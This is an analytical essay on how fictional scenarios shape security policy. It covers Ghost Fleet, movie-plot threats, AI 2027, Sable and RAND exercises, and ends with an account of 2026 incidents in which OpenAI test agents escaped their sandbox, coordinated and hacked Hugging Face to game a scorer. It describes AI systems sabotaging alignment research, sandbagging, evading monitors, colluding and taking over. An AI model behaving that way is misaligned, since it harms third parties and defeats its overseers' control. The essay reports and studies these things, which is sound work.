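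Singer and Cole, who wrote the British stories, keep much closer to the present. Singer is a political scientist and Cole a former defence reporter. Their novel *Ghost Fleet* (2015) imagines a war between the United States and China in which sabotaged microchips disable American weapons, and its hundreds of endnotes document the technology. They call their method "useful fiction" or FICINT (fictional intelligence), and their main rule is that every device in a story must already exist or be in development. Armed services put *Ghost Fleet* on reading lists for officers, which shows that soldiers read it but not that it made them better prepared.

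The endnotes are an improvement on *The Cobra Event*, whose readers could not easily tell the sound half from the invented half. But they do not solve the problem that Tversky and Kahneman found. Even if each of ten technologies is real and carefully documented, the sequence of events that brings all ten together may still be very unlikely. It is also somewhat odd that defence ministries in two countries looked to the same two men for fresh imagination.

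### Movie plots and pre-emptive action

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, made the best-known objection to using fiction as a source of warning. In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, a 2005 essay for Wired, he complained that officials prepared for vivid and specific stories, such as terrorists spreading anthrax from crop dusters, and neglected the general danger. He called these stories movie-plot threats. A defence against one of them is useful only if officials have guessed correctly, and an attacker who sees the defence can choose a different plot.

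A hypothetical city has 400 crowded places and $40 million to spend. After a film about an attack on a stadium, the mayor spends it all on guards for the stadium. If attackers choose a target at random, the guards are in the right place one time in 400. If attackers check for guards first, they will usually go elsewhere. The same money spent on detectives might expose a plot against any of the 400 places, and ambulances would be useful after an attack on any of them. Schneier recommends spending on investigation, intelligence and emergency response, and Dahl's figures on informants and tips support him.

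In 2006 Schneier began an annual contest on his blog for the most frightening plausible plot, and his readers sent in hundreds, partly as a joke. If amateurs will produce hundreds of scenarios for nothing, a ministry does not need to pay for more through programmes like those in the table, but it does need help deciding which ones matter.

Advocates can fairly reply that Schneier is criticizing a bad use of fiction. Reagan's question about one computer at NORAD led to a policy for computers throughout the government, and Clinton bought antibiotics after reading about one virus. Both measures pass Schneier's test, because neither depended on the plot coming true. Singer and Cole also say they want busy officials to absorb research they would otherwise leave unread, not to predict anything, and a story is easier to finish and remember than a report. Ware's experience supports them, since his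 paper had made little difference in 16 years and a film got an answer from the Pentagon in a week.

That reply concedes that fiction is a means of persuasion, and it can persuade people of false warnings as well as true ones. Marieke de Goede, a political scientist who studies security, has a similar concern. Her *Beyond Risk* (2008) borrows the term "premediation" from the media scholar Richard Grusin for the practice of imagining many possible disasters in advance so that none comes as a shock. She argues that such scenarios can have effects even if they are inaccurate. Once officials have pictured a catastrophe vividly enough, they may feel entitled to act against it immediately, and the people they act against may have done nothing. Her later work on terrorist financing examines how governments freeze people's money because of what they might do with it, on suspicion too weak to convict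 anyone.

The strongest illustration of the danger is a remark Condoleezza Rice made about Iraq on CNN on 8 September 2002. She conceded that nobody could be sure how soon Saddam Hussein might obtain nuclear weapons, and added, "We don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud." The evidence was incomplete, as it had been before the attacks of 11 September, and many officials had concluded from those attacks that waiting for proof could be fatal. Rice's image made the uncertainty sound like a reason to act. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, and inspectors found no nuclear weapons programme there.

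De Goede's argument applies more strongly to some responses than to others. Stronger cockpit doors and stockpiled antibiotics harm nobody if the imagined attack never comes, whereas invading a country or freezing a bank account does harm immediately. Advocates can also answer that writers should continue their stories into the consequences. A novel that followed the invasion of Iraq as far as 2006 might have done more good than one that stopped at a nuclear explosion, and *The Day After* is entirely about consequences. But ministries usually pay writers to imagine what an enemy might do. They seldom commission stories in which the ministry itself makes things worse, and most ministers would not feel secure enough to circulate one.

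None of the sponsors in the table appears to have published an evaluation of whether its programme improved anyone's preparations or forecasts, though they can point to publications, readers and enthusiastic participants. Some of the missing evidence may be secret, because a sponsor cannot easily publish what its scenarios achieved without revealing them. Such a sponsor could still test its programme internally.

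Such a test would be fairly simple. A ministry could take 40 planning teams, give half of them a story and the other half a memo containing the same facts, and ask each team to find the weaknesses in a plan whose problems the organisers already knew. Judges who didn't know which team had read what could mark the answers, as in Gallop and Bischoff's torpedo experiment. To test forecasts, the ministry would have to record every scenario or score with a date and a probability, and keep the ones that failed. Cassandra would have been the easiest to test because it gave numerical scores to particular books and countries.

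## AI scenarios in fiction and forecasts, and how institutions have received them

Outsiders can test a scenario only if it contains dates and numbers, and most of the scenarios that defence ministries bought from novelists did not. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published online in April 2025, contains many. It follows artificial intelligence from mid-2025, often month by month, and gives figures for revenue, computing power and test scores, so readers can check how accurate it has been. In one of its two endings, nearly everyone dies. JD Vance, the US vice president, has said he read it, so one can also ask whether anyone in government acted on it.

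An official can read a scenario, and an agency can rehearse one, without changing any rule or budget. Evidence that people have read AI scenarios is easy to find, and there is a fair amount about exercises, but there is very little evidence that a particular story changed a law or shifted funding.

### Writing the story twice

Kokotajlo is a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In August 2021 he wrote a shorter forecast that, by his team's account, got many things wrong but predicted US controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason by writing out intermediate steps. He founded the AI Futures Project to produce a sequel. Lifland, who joined him, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting programme.

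In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says he wrote most of the first draft in early 2024. The team worked forward one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and started over. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and received comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, which Lifland thinks contributed greatly to the scenario's success.

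The team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, but any scenario writer who always picks the most likely outcome will produce a story with no surprises. In Lifland's example, each month has a 3 per cent chance of some extraordinary event, so the most likely outcome in any given month is that none happens. Over 24 months, however, the chance of at least one is about 52 per cent. A realistic story therefore needs some unlikely events, even though critics can easily attack each one. Lifland suspects that the team included too few.

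When the team began writing, the year in the title, 2027, was Kokotajlo's median, meaning he thought there was a 50 per cent chance of full automation by then. His median had moved later by the time of publication, but 2027 was still the team's modal year, the single most likely one. A year can be the most likely even if it has, say, only a 15 per cent chance and most of the probability falls after it. Most people would read the title as a prediction. In November 2025, seven months after publication, the team added a note to the website to explain what the date meant.

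### OpenBrain and its agents

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains AI systems mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026, its system Agent-1 is helping it make progress on algorithms 50% faster than it would otherwise. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027. In February, China steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which codes better than any human. By September, Agent-4 is producing a year's worth of progress every week.

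OpenBrain's staff cannot set these systems' goals directly. They reward success at difficult tasks and answers that look honest, because outside a few checkable subjects they can't tell which answers are honest. Agent-4 develops its own goals during this training. It quietly sabotages research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Monitors notice that when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do them badly.

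In AI 2027, a whistleblower leaks a memo from the safety team at OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, to the New York Times in October 2027. A committee of company and government representatives then has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. In the ending that the forecasting team wrote first and thought more likely, the committee keeps using Agent-4. The AI systems gradually take over research, government and industry, and in 2030 they kill almost all humans with a biological weapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and switches to a safer design, which works.

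Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried for a while to write a version of the hopeful ending in which humanity needed less luck and had more than two or three months to solve alignment, but they couldn't make the international politics believable. Writing a story out in full helps reveal such problems, because an agreement between two countries to slow down looks easy until somebody has to explain who proposes it and why the other side believes them. The team's difficulty is weaker evidence about the world, since it may come more from the writers' limits than from real obstacles to an agreement.

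The story also supplies some indicators, in the 9/11 Commission's sense. A government could watch for an attempt to steal model weights, a widening gap between what a company uses internally and what it sells, or a model that improves when somebody adds noise to it. It could do so without accepting the story's date or either of its endings.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Critics have mainly attacked the forecast of when AI would automate coding. It relies on a measure called a time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model with an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds four times out of five at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024, and about every four months after that.

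The arithmetic shows how much depends on whether the doublings speed up. The best models in the spring of 2025 had an 80 per cent horizon of roughly 15 minutes. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 13 doublings away:

- if every doubling takes four months, 13 of them take 52 months, and the horizon reaches a year in the summer of 2029
- if the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, 13 of them take about 30 months, and the horizon reaches a year in the autumn of 2027

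Under the second assumption, the doubling times of 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on add up to a total that approaches 40 months but never exceeds it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 40 months, and at that point the horizon is infinite. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out that the accelerating version of the team's model behaves like this almost regardless of where it starts. If the models of 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks, the curve would still have reached infinity at the same time. The forecast hardly depends on how good current systems are, so it doesn't use much of the evidence.

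An accelerating trend isn't absurd in itself. Someone who can manage a six-month project probably needs few new skills to manage a twelve-month one, and an infinite horizon only means that the length of a task no longer matters. But the team had little data showing that the trend was accelerating at that rate. In July 2025 they revised the model, which moved its median back by a year and a half, and in December they replaced a published graph because they had drawn its curve incorrectly.

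Lifland told AXRP that the team finished the timing forecasts fairly late, when changing the story's dates would have meant a lot of rewriting, and that it used them mainly to explain its reasoning. The story's date came from the forecasters' judgement, so a fault in the model does not refute it. But anyone who trusted the date because it seemed to come from a mathematical model had less reason to trust it than they thought.

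### Sixty-five per cent

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story's first nine months with what had happened. Most quantitative forecasters never publish such a comparison, and no sponsor of the fiction programmes has published one.

| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
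| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that, overall, progress on the quantities they could measure had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The story's AI systems begin to take off at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the takeoff to late 2027 and the arrival of superintelligence from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. The two also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for this gave them a range from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

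The figure of 65 per cent depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. The graders explained that they averaged within each category first so that computing power would not dominate. A plain average of the 15 gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. The assessment of the time horizon forecast also depends on the comparison used. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team mistakenly published.

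One of the worst scores, 17 per cent, was for the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, which matters more than anything else to the plot. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that the score was so low mostly because the team had changed its mind about how large the speed-up already was in early 2025. That explanation is fair, but it also means that the team had misjudged the present, which is usually easier to get right than the future.

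The qualitative predictions did better. As predicted, agents that could book a trip or order a meal appeared but did not catch on, while coding agents spread quickly. The graders, who were assessing their own predictions, admit that some of these were easy and that a passage about how companies train models was already true when they published it. One reader objected in the comments that it no longer made sense to call any company the leader, since different companies were ahead at different things.

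The scenario's record since February is still mixed. In the story, the leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. In September Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's recurring revenue was near $70 billion, and Bloomberg reported that the company was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander credits the scenario with predicting the rapid takeover by coding agents in early 2026. The claim is reasonable, though he helped to write the scenario.

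All these grades cover the part of the story that its writers considered well grounded. They wrote at the time that their forecast up to the end of 2026 mostly extended existing trends, and that their uncertainty increased substantially after that. A good score for revenue in 2025 is weak evidence about whether an AI system would sabotage alignment research in 2027. The time horizon will also soon stop being a reliable measure of the speed of progress, because METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

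### The vice president's reading

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* claims that millions of people, including JD Vance, have read the scenario. The evidence about Vance comes from an interview he gave in Rome to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. Catholic World Report's *In new interview, JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his* (21 May 2025) describes the interview as mostly about religion and immigration.

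thezvi, in *AI #117*, reproduces the part about AI. Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," adding that he hadn't listened to the podcast. He did not give a title, but Douthat had recently interviewed Kokotajlo about *AI 2027*, so there is little doubt which paper he meant. Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

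In the scenario, OpenBrain's executives use almost the same argument in October 2027, just before the decision that leads to everyone's death. Some readers therefore concluded that the scenario had failed, and had even strengthened the case for racing China. Others thought it remarkable that Vance, as vice president, would treat a pause as an open question at all. Three months earlier, at a summit in Paris, he had said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". But US politicians worried about Chinese competition long before 2025, and Douthat, not Vance, brought up the pause, so the interview is poor evidence that the scenario moved Vance in either direction.

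His other answers drew little on the story. He expected change to be relatively slow and compared AI to the cash machine, which had not abolished bank tellers. He thought self-driving technology would let truck drivers get more sleep. He worried most about teenagers forming attachments to chatbots, and about a world with "no cybersecurity". A year later, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his views would translate into policy, and quoted a Stanford professor who thought no country had a well-considered plan for AI's effects on jobs.

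Another influential essay, *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also reached someone close to power. thezvi names Ivanka Trump as a reader and quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who argues that senior politicians will read something whether one likes them or not, so a writer may prefer that they read his essay instead of a routine news explainer. That is a sensible reason to write such essays, but politicians can read one without issuing an order or appropriating money in response.

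The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a course of action for governments and is not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, until 2040. The economy still grows so fast that only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues were "not exactly de-growthers", but accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, dismissed the plan.

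On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo recommended "scenario scrutiny", which means working through what would happen if somebody carried out a plan. He said many plans fail this test, including the plan to muddle through. The method resembles a premortem, and it should be useful to an official even if every date in *AI 2027* is wrong.

### Sable, and a memo from 2028

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a story about an AI system called Sable. Sable escapes its developers' control, obtains money and human helpers, and releases a virus that leaves survivors prone to cancer. Governments then depend on AI to provide treatments and replace the workers they have lost, and give it more and more computing power until it no longer needs people.

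Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect events to follow the path in the Sable story. They claim that the ending is much easier to predict than the route, just as anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without knowing the moves. This is a good answer to the complaint that the story's cancer-causing virus is far-fetched. It also means that the story, however frightening, cannot show that the ending is likely. That conclusion has to rest on the book's argument that developers don't know how to control what a powerful system tries to do.

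Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, endorsed the book, and it became a bestseller. It proposes an international ban on building superintelligence, which would need new treaties. No government has adopted the proposal.

In February 2026, Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors, published a scenario written as a memo from June 2028. It describes companies replacing office workers with AI. The workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut costs by buying more AI. Borrowers then default, unemployment passes 10 per cent and share prices collapse. The firm called this a scenario, not a prediction.

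Financial reporters linked the memo to a fall in US share prices on the next trading day, particularly among companies it had named, though investors were also reacting to news about tariffs. If the memo contributed, that was an unusually fast response to a piece of fiction. Traders may have sold because they believed the story or because they expected other traders to sell. The people who responded were managing their own money, whereas a finance ministry that took the memo seriously would have to ask different questions, such as how much tax revenue it would lose if office wages fell by a tenth.

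### Rehearsing an AI crisis

Governments can test how they would respond to such events by having officials play them out. Britain's Government Office for Science started by writing the scenarios. For the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it worked with experts from industry, universities and government to produce five scenarios for 2030. In one, highly capable systems behave unpredictably. Another involves mass disruption of jobs, and a third involves a wide range of uncontrolled misuse. In the fourth, the world seems to be benefiting from systems that nobody fully understands, and in the fifth, AI disappoints.

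Including a scenario in which AI disappoints was wise, because a set containing only disasters makes disaster look certain. The office gave no probabilities, which avoids the error Tetlock's experts made when they estimated the probabilities of too many futures at once. The scenarios did not lead to the funding, because the government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in the spring of 2023, months before it published them. That taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute.

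RAND has run "Day After" exercises about crises involving advanced AI. In one, reported in 2025 under the name "Robot Insurgency", participants acted as the president's senior national security advisers during a series of damaging cyberattacks. At first they did not know whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or an AI system acting on its own was responsible. Their choices depended heavily on the answer, since a government can threaten a state but not software running on thousands of computers. RAND's researchers concluded that the government needed better ways to identify who or what was behind such an attack, and response plans prepared in advance.

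Like the Learjet exercise of 1998, this one identified a specific gap that officials could close without believing the whole scenario. The value of that finding depends on whether anybody then pays for the technical staff and writes the plans, which an exercise report cannot show.

*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game by researchers including Shahar Avin and Ross Gruetzemacher, covers years instead of days. Players run governments and technology companies, choose which AI capabilities to develop, and decide whether to cooperate. In 2024 its designers reviewed 43 games played over four years by people from government, industry and universities. Races between companies and between countries recurred. Games that ended well nearly always involved cooperation between players with strong reasons to compete.

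The designers wrote the rules, so the result partly reflects what they already believed. If the rules reward the first team to build a powerful system, players will race. The games are better evidence that intelligent people can see the danger of a race and still join it. Kokotajlo's team drew on about 25 of its own exercises for *AI 2027*. These raise the same problem, because a forecaster should not check a story with a game they designed around it.

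### "Science-fiction risks"

In the scenario *AI 2027*, officials underestimate the pace of progress partly because superintelligence "sounds like science fiction". The computer scientist Andrew Ng raised a similar objection in 2024 to a California bill that would have required companies to take precautions against their largest models causing catastrophic harm. He complained that the bill would make developers liable for "science-fiction risks", and argued that legislators should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, as they do with electric motors. The governor vetoed the bill that September, giving his own reasons.

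The investor Marc Andreessen went further in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes how critics appear in it as Luddites or communists, alongside Frankenstein and the Terminator. In an essay that June, Andreessen also argued that AI is a machine and will no more come alive than a toaster will. But Agent-4 in *AI 2027* pursues the wrong goals because its training rewarded them, not because it comes alive. Experiments can test whether training has this effect, and several had found early signs of it by the time the scenario came out.

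Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argued that language models lacked the memory, planning and understanding of the physical world that even a cat has. That argument is a much better kind of objection because evidence could prove it wrong. His claim about planning has weakened as models have learned to complete software tasks that take people many hours. His claim about the physical world has held up better, though a system that writes code and sends emails can do a lot of damage without understanding the physical world.

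David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. In those narratives, he argued, one model would improve itself and leave the others behind, whereas several companies were actually leapfrogging one another. He was right that the race was close, as the February 2026 grading confirmed. But in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does not pull away until 2027, and a close race could make it harder for any company to slow down. The AI Futures Project later published a story about that possibility, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which opens with a four-way race.

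Others rejected the forecast for lack of evidence. Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, told the New York Times when *AI 2027* came out that it did not seem grounded in scientific evidence or in how AI was actually developing. When Jasmine Sun asked Kokotajlo about the charge that it was "just sci-fi", he replied that most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point, while he had been trying to guess what would happen. But a sincere guess can still be poorly grounded, which was Farhadi's complaint.

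Calling a scenario "science fiction" does not show whether it is likely. Officials who stop thinking about a scenario for that reason are doing what Schelling described, treating the unfamiliar as improbable. Films can have the opposite effect, making a machine rebellion seem more likely because it is easy to picture, though President Biden was already worried about AI before he watched *Mission: Impossible*. It is more useful to ask which step in a scenario could not happen, and the objections from Ng, LeCun and Sacks are valuable to the extent that they identify such a step.

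### Harms already under way

Other critics accept that stories about the future influence governments, but regret it. They argue that politicians who worry about extinction neglect the people AI is already harming through biased decisions, surveillance and badly paid work. Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition commissioner, told the BBC in June 2023 that extinction was possible but unlikely, and that discrimination was the more pressing danger.

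Oldenburg and Papyshev studied this disagreement by comparing one text from each of three camps. MIRI's *The Problem* represents people who fear extinction, Andreessen's manifesto represents accelerationists, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics concerned with existing injustice. They compared the texts' accounts of the future, who will win and lose, the role of science, and how much people can change.

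Oldenburg and Papyshev found that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all present the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the remedy on offer. MIRI predicts extinction without a global off-switch, Andreessen predicts abundance if governments stay out of the way, and DAIR predicts worsening inequality unless communities gain power over research. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that this framing narrows the choices governments consider. They recommend collecting evidence of actual harms, testing policies on a small scale and revising them.

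Three texts can show that the camps reason alike in this respect, but not that their stories have crowded anything out. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not explain how such ideas reach policymakers. Some of their own examples suggest that governments can attend to both kinds of danger. They describe the UK's AI Security Institute as working on loss of control as well as bias and misuse, and the European Union's AI Act as concerned mainly with present harms.

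In three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. Participants who read headlines about AI destroying humanity became more worried about that, but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and immediate harms remained their greater concern. This is evidence against the idea that worrying more about one risk makes the public worry less about others. It is weaker evidence about parliaments and research funders, which have limited time and money to divide.

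Oldenburg and Papyshev also address the strongest objection to their proposal, that evidence of a catastrophe may arrive too late to be useful. They answer that governments can treat scenarios as hypotheses, and that nuclear regulators improved their rules by learning from accidents such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They acknowledge that nobody can learn from an accident that leaves no survivors. Fukushima is also an awkward example, because TEPCO had been waiting for firmer evidence before the accident. Learning from experience works best when smaller accidents come first and someone is required to respond to them.

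### Stories in the training data

Some critics worry that a scenario may help bring about what it describes. The notes to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* record a guest's complaint that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* "hyperstition the race", meaning that they encourage the United States and China to compete by describing a contest between them as inevitable. Vance's answer to Douthat shows why someone might worry about this, though the idea of a race is common in speeches about China and Vance could have got it there.

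The same worry applies to AI systems, and researchers can test it experimentally. A language model learns to continue text from a vast number of documents, including novels about murderous computers and essays about how a real AI system might deceive its makers. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a newly trained model as able to imitate any kind of author. Later training fixes it in the role of a helpful assistant. If most of what the model has read about AI assistants concerns treacherous ones, it may learn to be somewhat treacherous in that role. They suggest that this is why science fiction tropes seem to appear in the behaviour of real systems.

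Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the idea in a January 2026 paper by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on varying numbers of documents about AI behaviour. Models trained on more documents about misbehaving AI systems chose harmful actions more often when the researchers questioned them. Extra documents about AI systems behaving well reduced the rate of such choices from 45 per cent to 9 per cent. Further training to turn the raw models into assistants weakened the differences but did not remove them.

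This is good evidence of a causal effect, because the researchers controlled the models' training data. But the models were far smaller than frontier AI, the extra documents were synthetic, and the models only chose answers to questions, which is different from sabotaging a company's research. One novel or website is also a tiny part of a commercial model's training data.

Based on the experiment, developers can leave some documents out of the training data, or add many more about AI systems that behave well, which is easier than asking people to stop publishing warnings. Leaving documents out has a drawback in *AI 2027* itself, where OpenBrain removes mentions of its hidden safety tests from the training data and Agent-3 works out that the tests exist, partly because the mentions are missing.

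## The AI incidents of 2026 and the warnings that came before them

In July 2026, fifteen months after *AI 2027* appeared, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computers. Each test gave a task to an agent, a copy of a model that works by itself with tools such as a web browser. Without being told to, some agents got out of the isolated environment OpenAI had built for the tests, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Until then, such behavior had appeared mostly in scenarios.

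The damage was modest. OpenAI wrote in a technical report of 26 August that agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The report includes a chronology timed to the minute, and three outside investigators published a separate account the same day. Inquiries into older disasters rarely had such precise evidence so soon of who noticed what and when.

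### Eight weeks of signs

The agents had begun leaving notes for one another in May, in a shared software service meant for something else. One agent needed a missing file and asked whether any other agent had it. The notes grew into a message board. OpenAI's staff had three chances to intervene before the break-in, and a fourth alert afterward led them to the cause.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
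|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The observation did not reach the leaders who later handled the July alert |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a test whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, evidence that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | Took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
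| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Stopped the tests, and connected them with Hugging Face the next day |

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter account published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should" instead of "could". "Should" seems right for 27 June, at least, because the responders already knew that agents were using the board and moving through the network.

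More signs emerged in September. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent the site oddly formatted files by 13 May. OpenAI had disclosed part of this in August. Wiedermann-Moeller thought that catching this activity at the time could have prevented the July attack. He may be right, but he knew what to look for. The researchers who checked his evidence also stressed that nothing showed the May attempt had succeeded.

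### What people had described beforehand

J. B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026) that researchers had warned for years that AI systems might find weaknesses in software and carry out complex attacks on their own. In his view, the warnings often stayed in technical reports and tabletop exercises, while politicians treated the danger as a future problem. One such exercise, RAND's "Robot Insurgency", had included uncertainty about who was responsible. The real attack involved the same uncertainty, and Hugging Face reported it to the police before it knew that the attacker was another company's software.

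OpenAI had also long known why an agent might try to cheat on a test, as the agents of 2026 did. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score without doing the task its designers intended. A decade earlier, the company's researchers had published a well-known example from an easier test, a boat-racing game in which a program kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race.

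The people who wrote ExploitGym, a test of 898 problems, warned more specifically that some of the problems might be impossible. OpenAI later confirmed that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them, or 22 per cent. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved problem was nearly 50 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. OpenAI's staff could have counted the unsolved problems before July without imagining an attack.

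Smaller escapes had already happened. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee who said the breach looked from outside like a big warning shot, but "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The day before it disclosed the breach, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down another internal model that got out of its test environment. In April, Anthropic, a rival AI company, had disclosed that a researcher having lunch in a park received an email from a model that should not have been able to send one.

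The most damaging evidence is a New York Times report of 29 September that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the breach. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the report's opening paragraphs, which describe the employees' worry that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

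The Times reporters had seen the messages, which are better evidence than recollection, but they relied on the employees' word that nothing changed. By the reporters' account, executives read the warning, answered it and put the schedule first, although the reporters described this as ignoring it. The warning was also accurate. OpenAI later confirmed that the software it used to watch for misbehaviour had not been running on these tests.

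### What surprised the specialists

The outside investigators were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

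The agents also organised themselves to some extent. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. The agent that had started the board gave its accumulated work to a successor with a larger computing budget, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results might help the others. A few read the board and declined to take part, and one wrote that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical".

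The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already found a way to produce the right answers, but reasoned that the scorer would disqualify them for their method. The scorer did not check the method, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions online, but agrees that none of this effort improved their scores.

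*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Cotra as writing that the incident was "orders of magnitude larger and more complex than previously documented misalignment incidents". One of the investigators called it "absolutely wild" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and included a section on what had been surprising. These people think about AI misbehaviour for a living, so their surprise is fairly good evidence that the scale was hard to foresee.

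Fiction offers only a partial precedent. The AI systems in *AI 2027* also work together in huge numbers, but the company in the story assigns them to do so. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks and found one another through a service meant to supply them with software. Still, the surprise was mainly about scale, because an OpenAI team had seen the message board in May, when it was small.

All these findings need some caution. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Jackson and Ford report that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the observation in May, and it could redact anything it had not made public. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models,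 which they valued at about $400,000. They admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but said they stood by their conclusions.

### The Commission's four steps at OpenAI

No investigator has judged OpenAI by the 9/11 Commission's four steps: imagination, indicators, collection and defences. Applying them is an interpretation of the published record, made with hindsight.

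OpenAI had partly taken the first step. It ran the tests because it expected its models to be capable of attacking computers, and it built the isolated environment to stop agents from making unauthorised outside connections. It had not prepared for agents in different tests to work together, and it described their coordination as "unexpected" in its report. A red team might have foreseen this by asking what an agent stuck on an impossible problem would lack. It would lack information, help and computing time, and thousands of other agents had some of each. Like the Commission's reasoning about flying lessons, this reasoning is easier in hindsight, since a red team would also have listed many things that agents never did.

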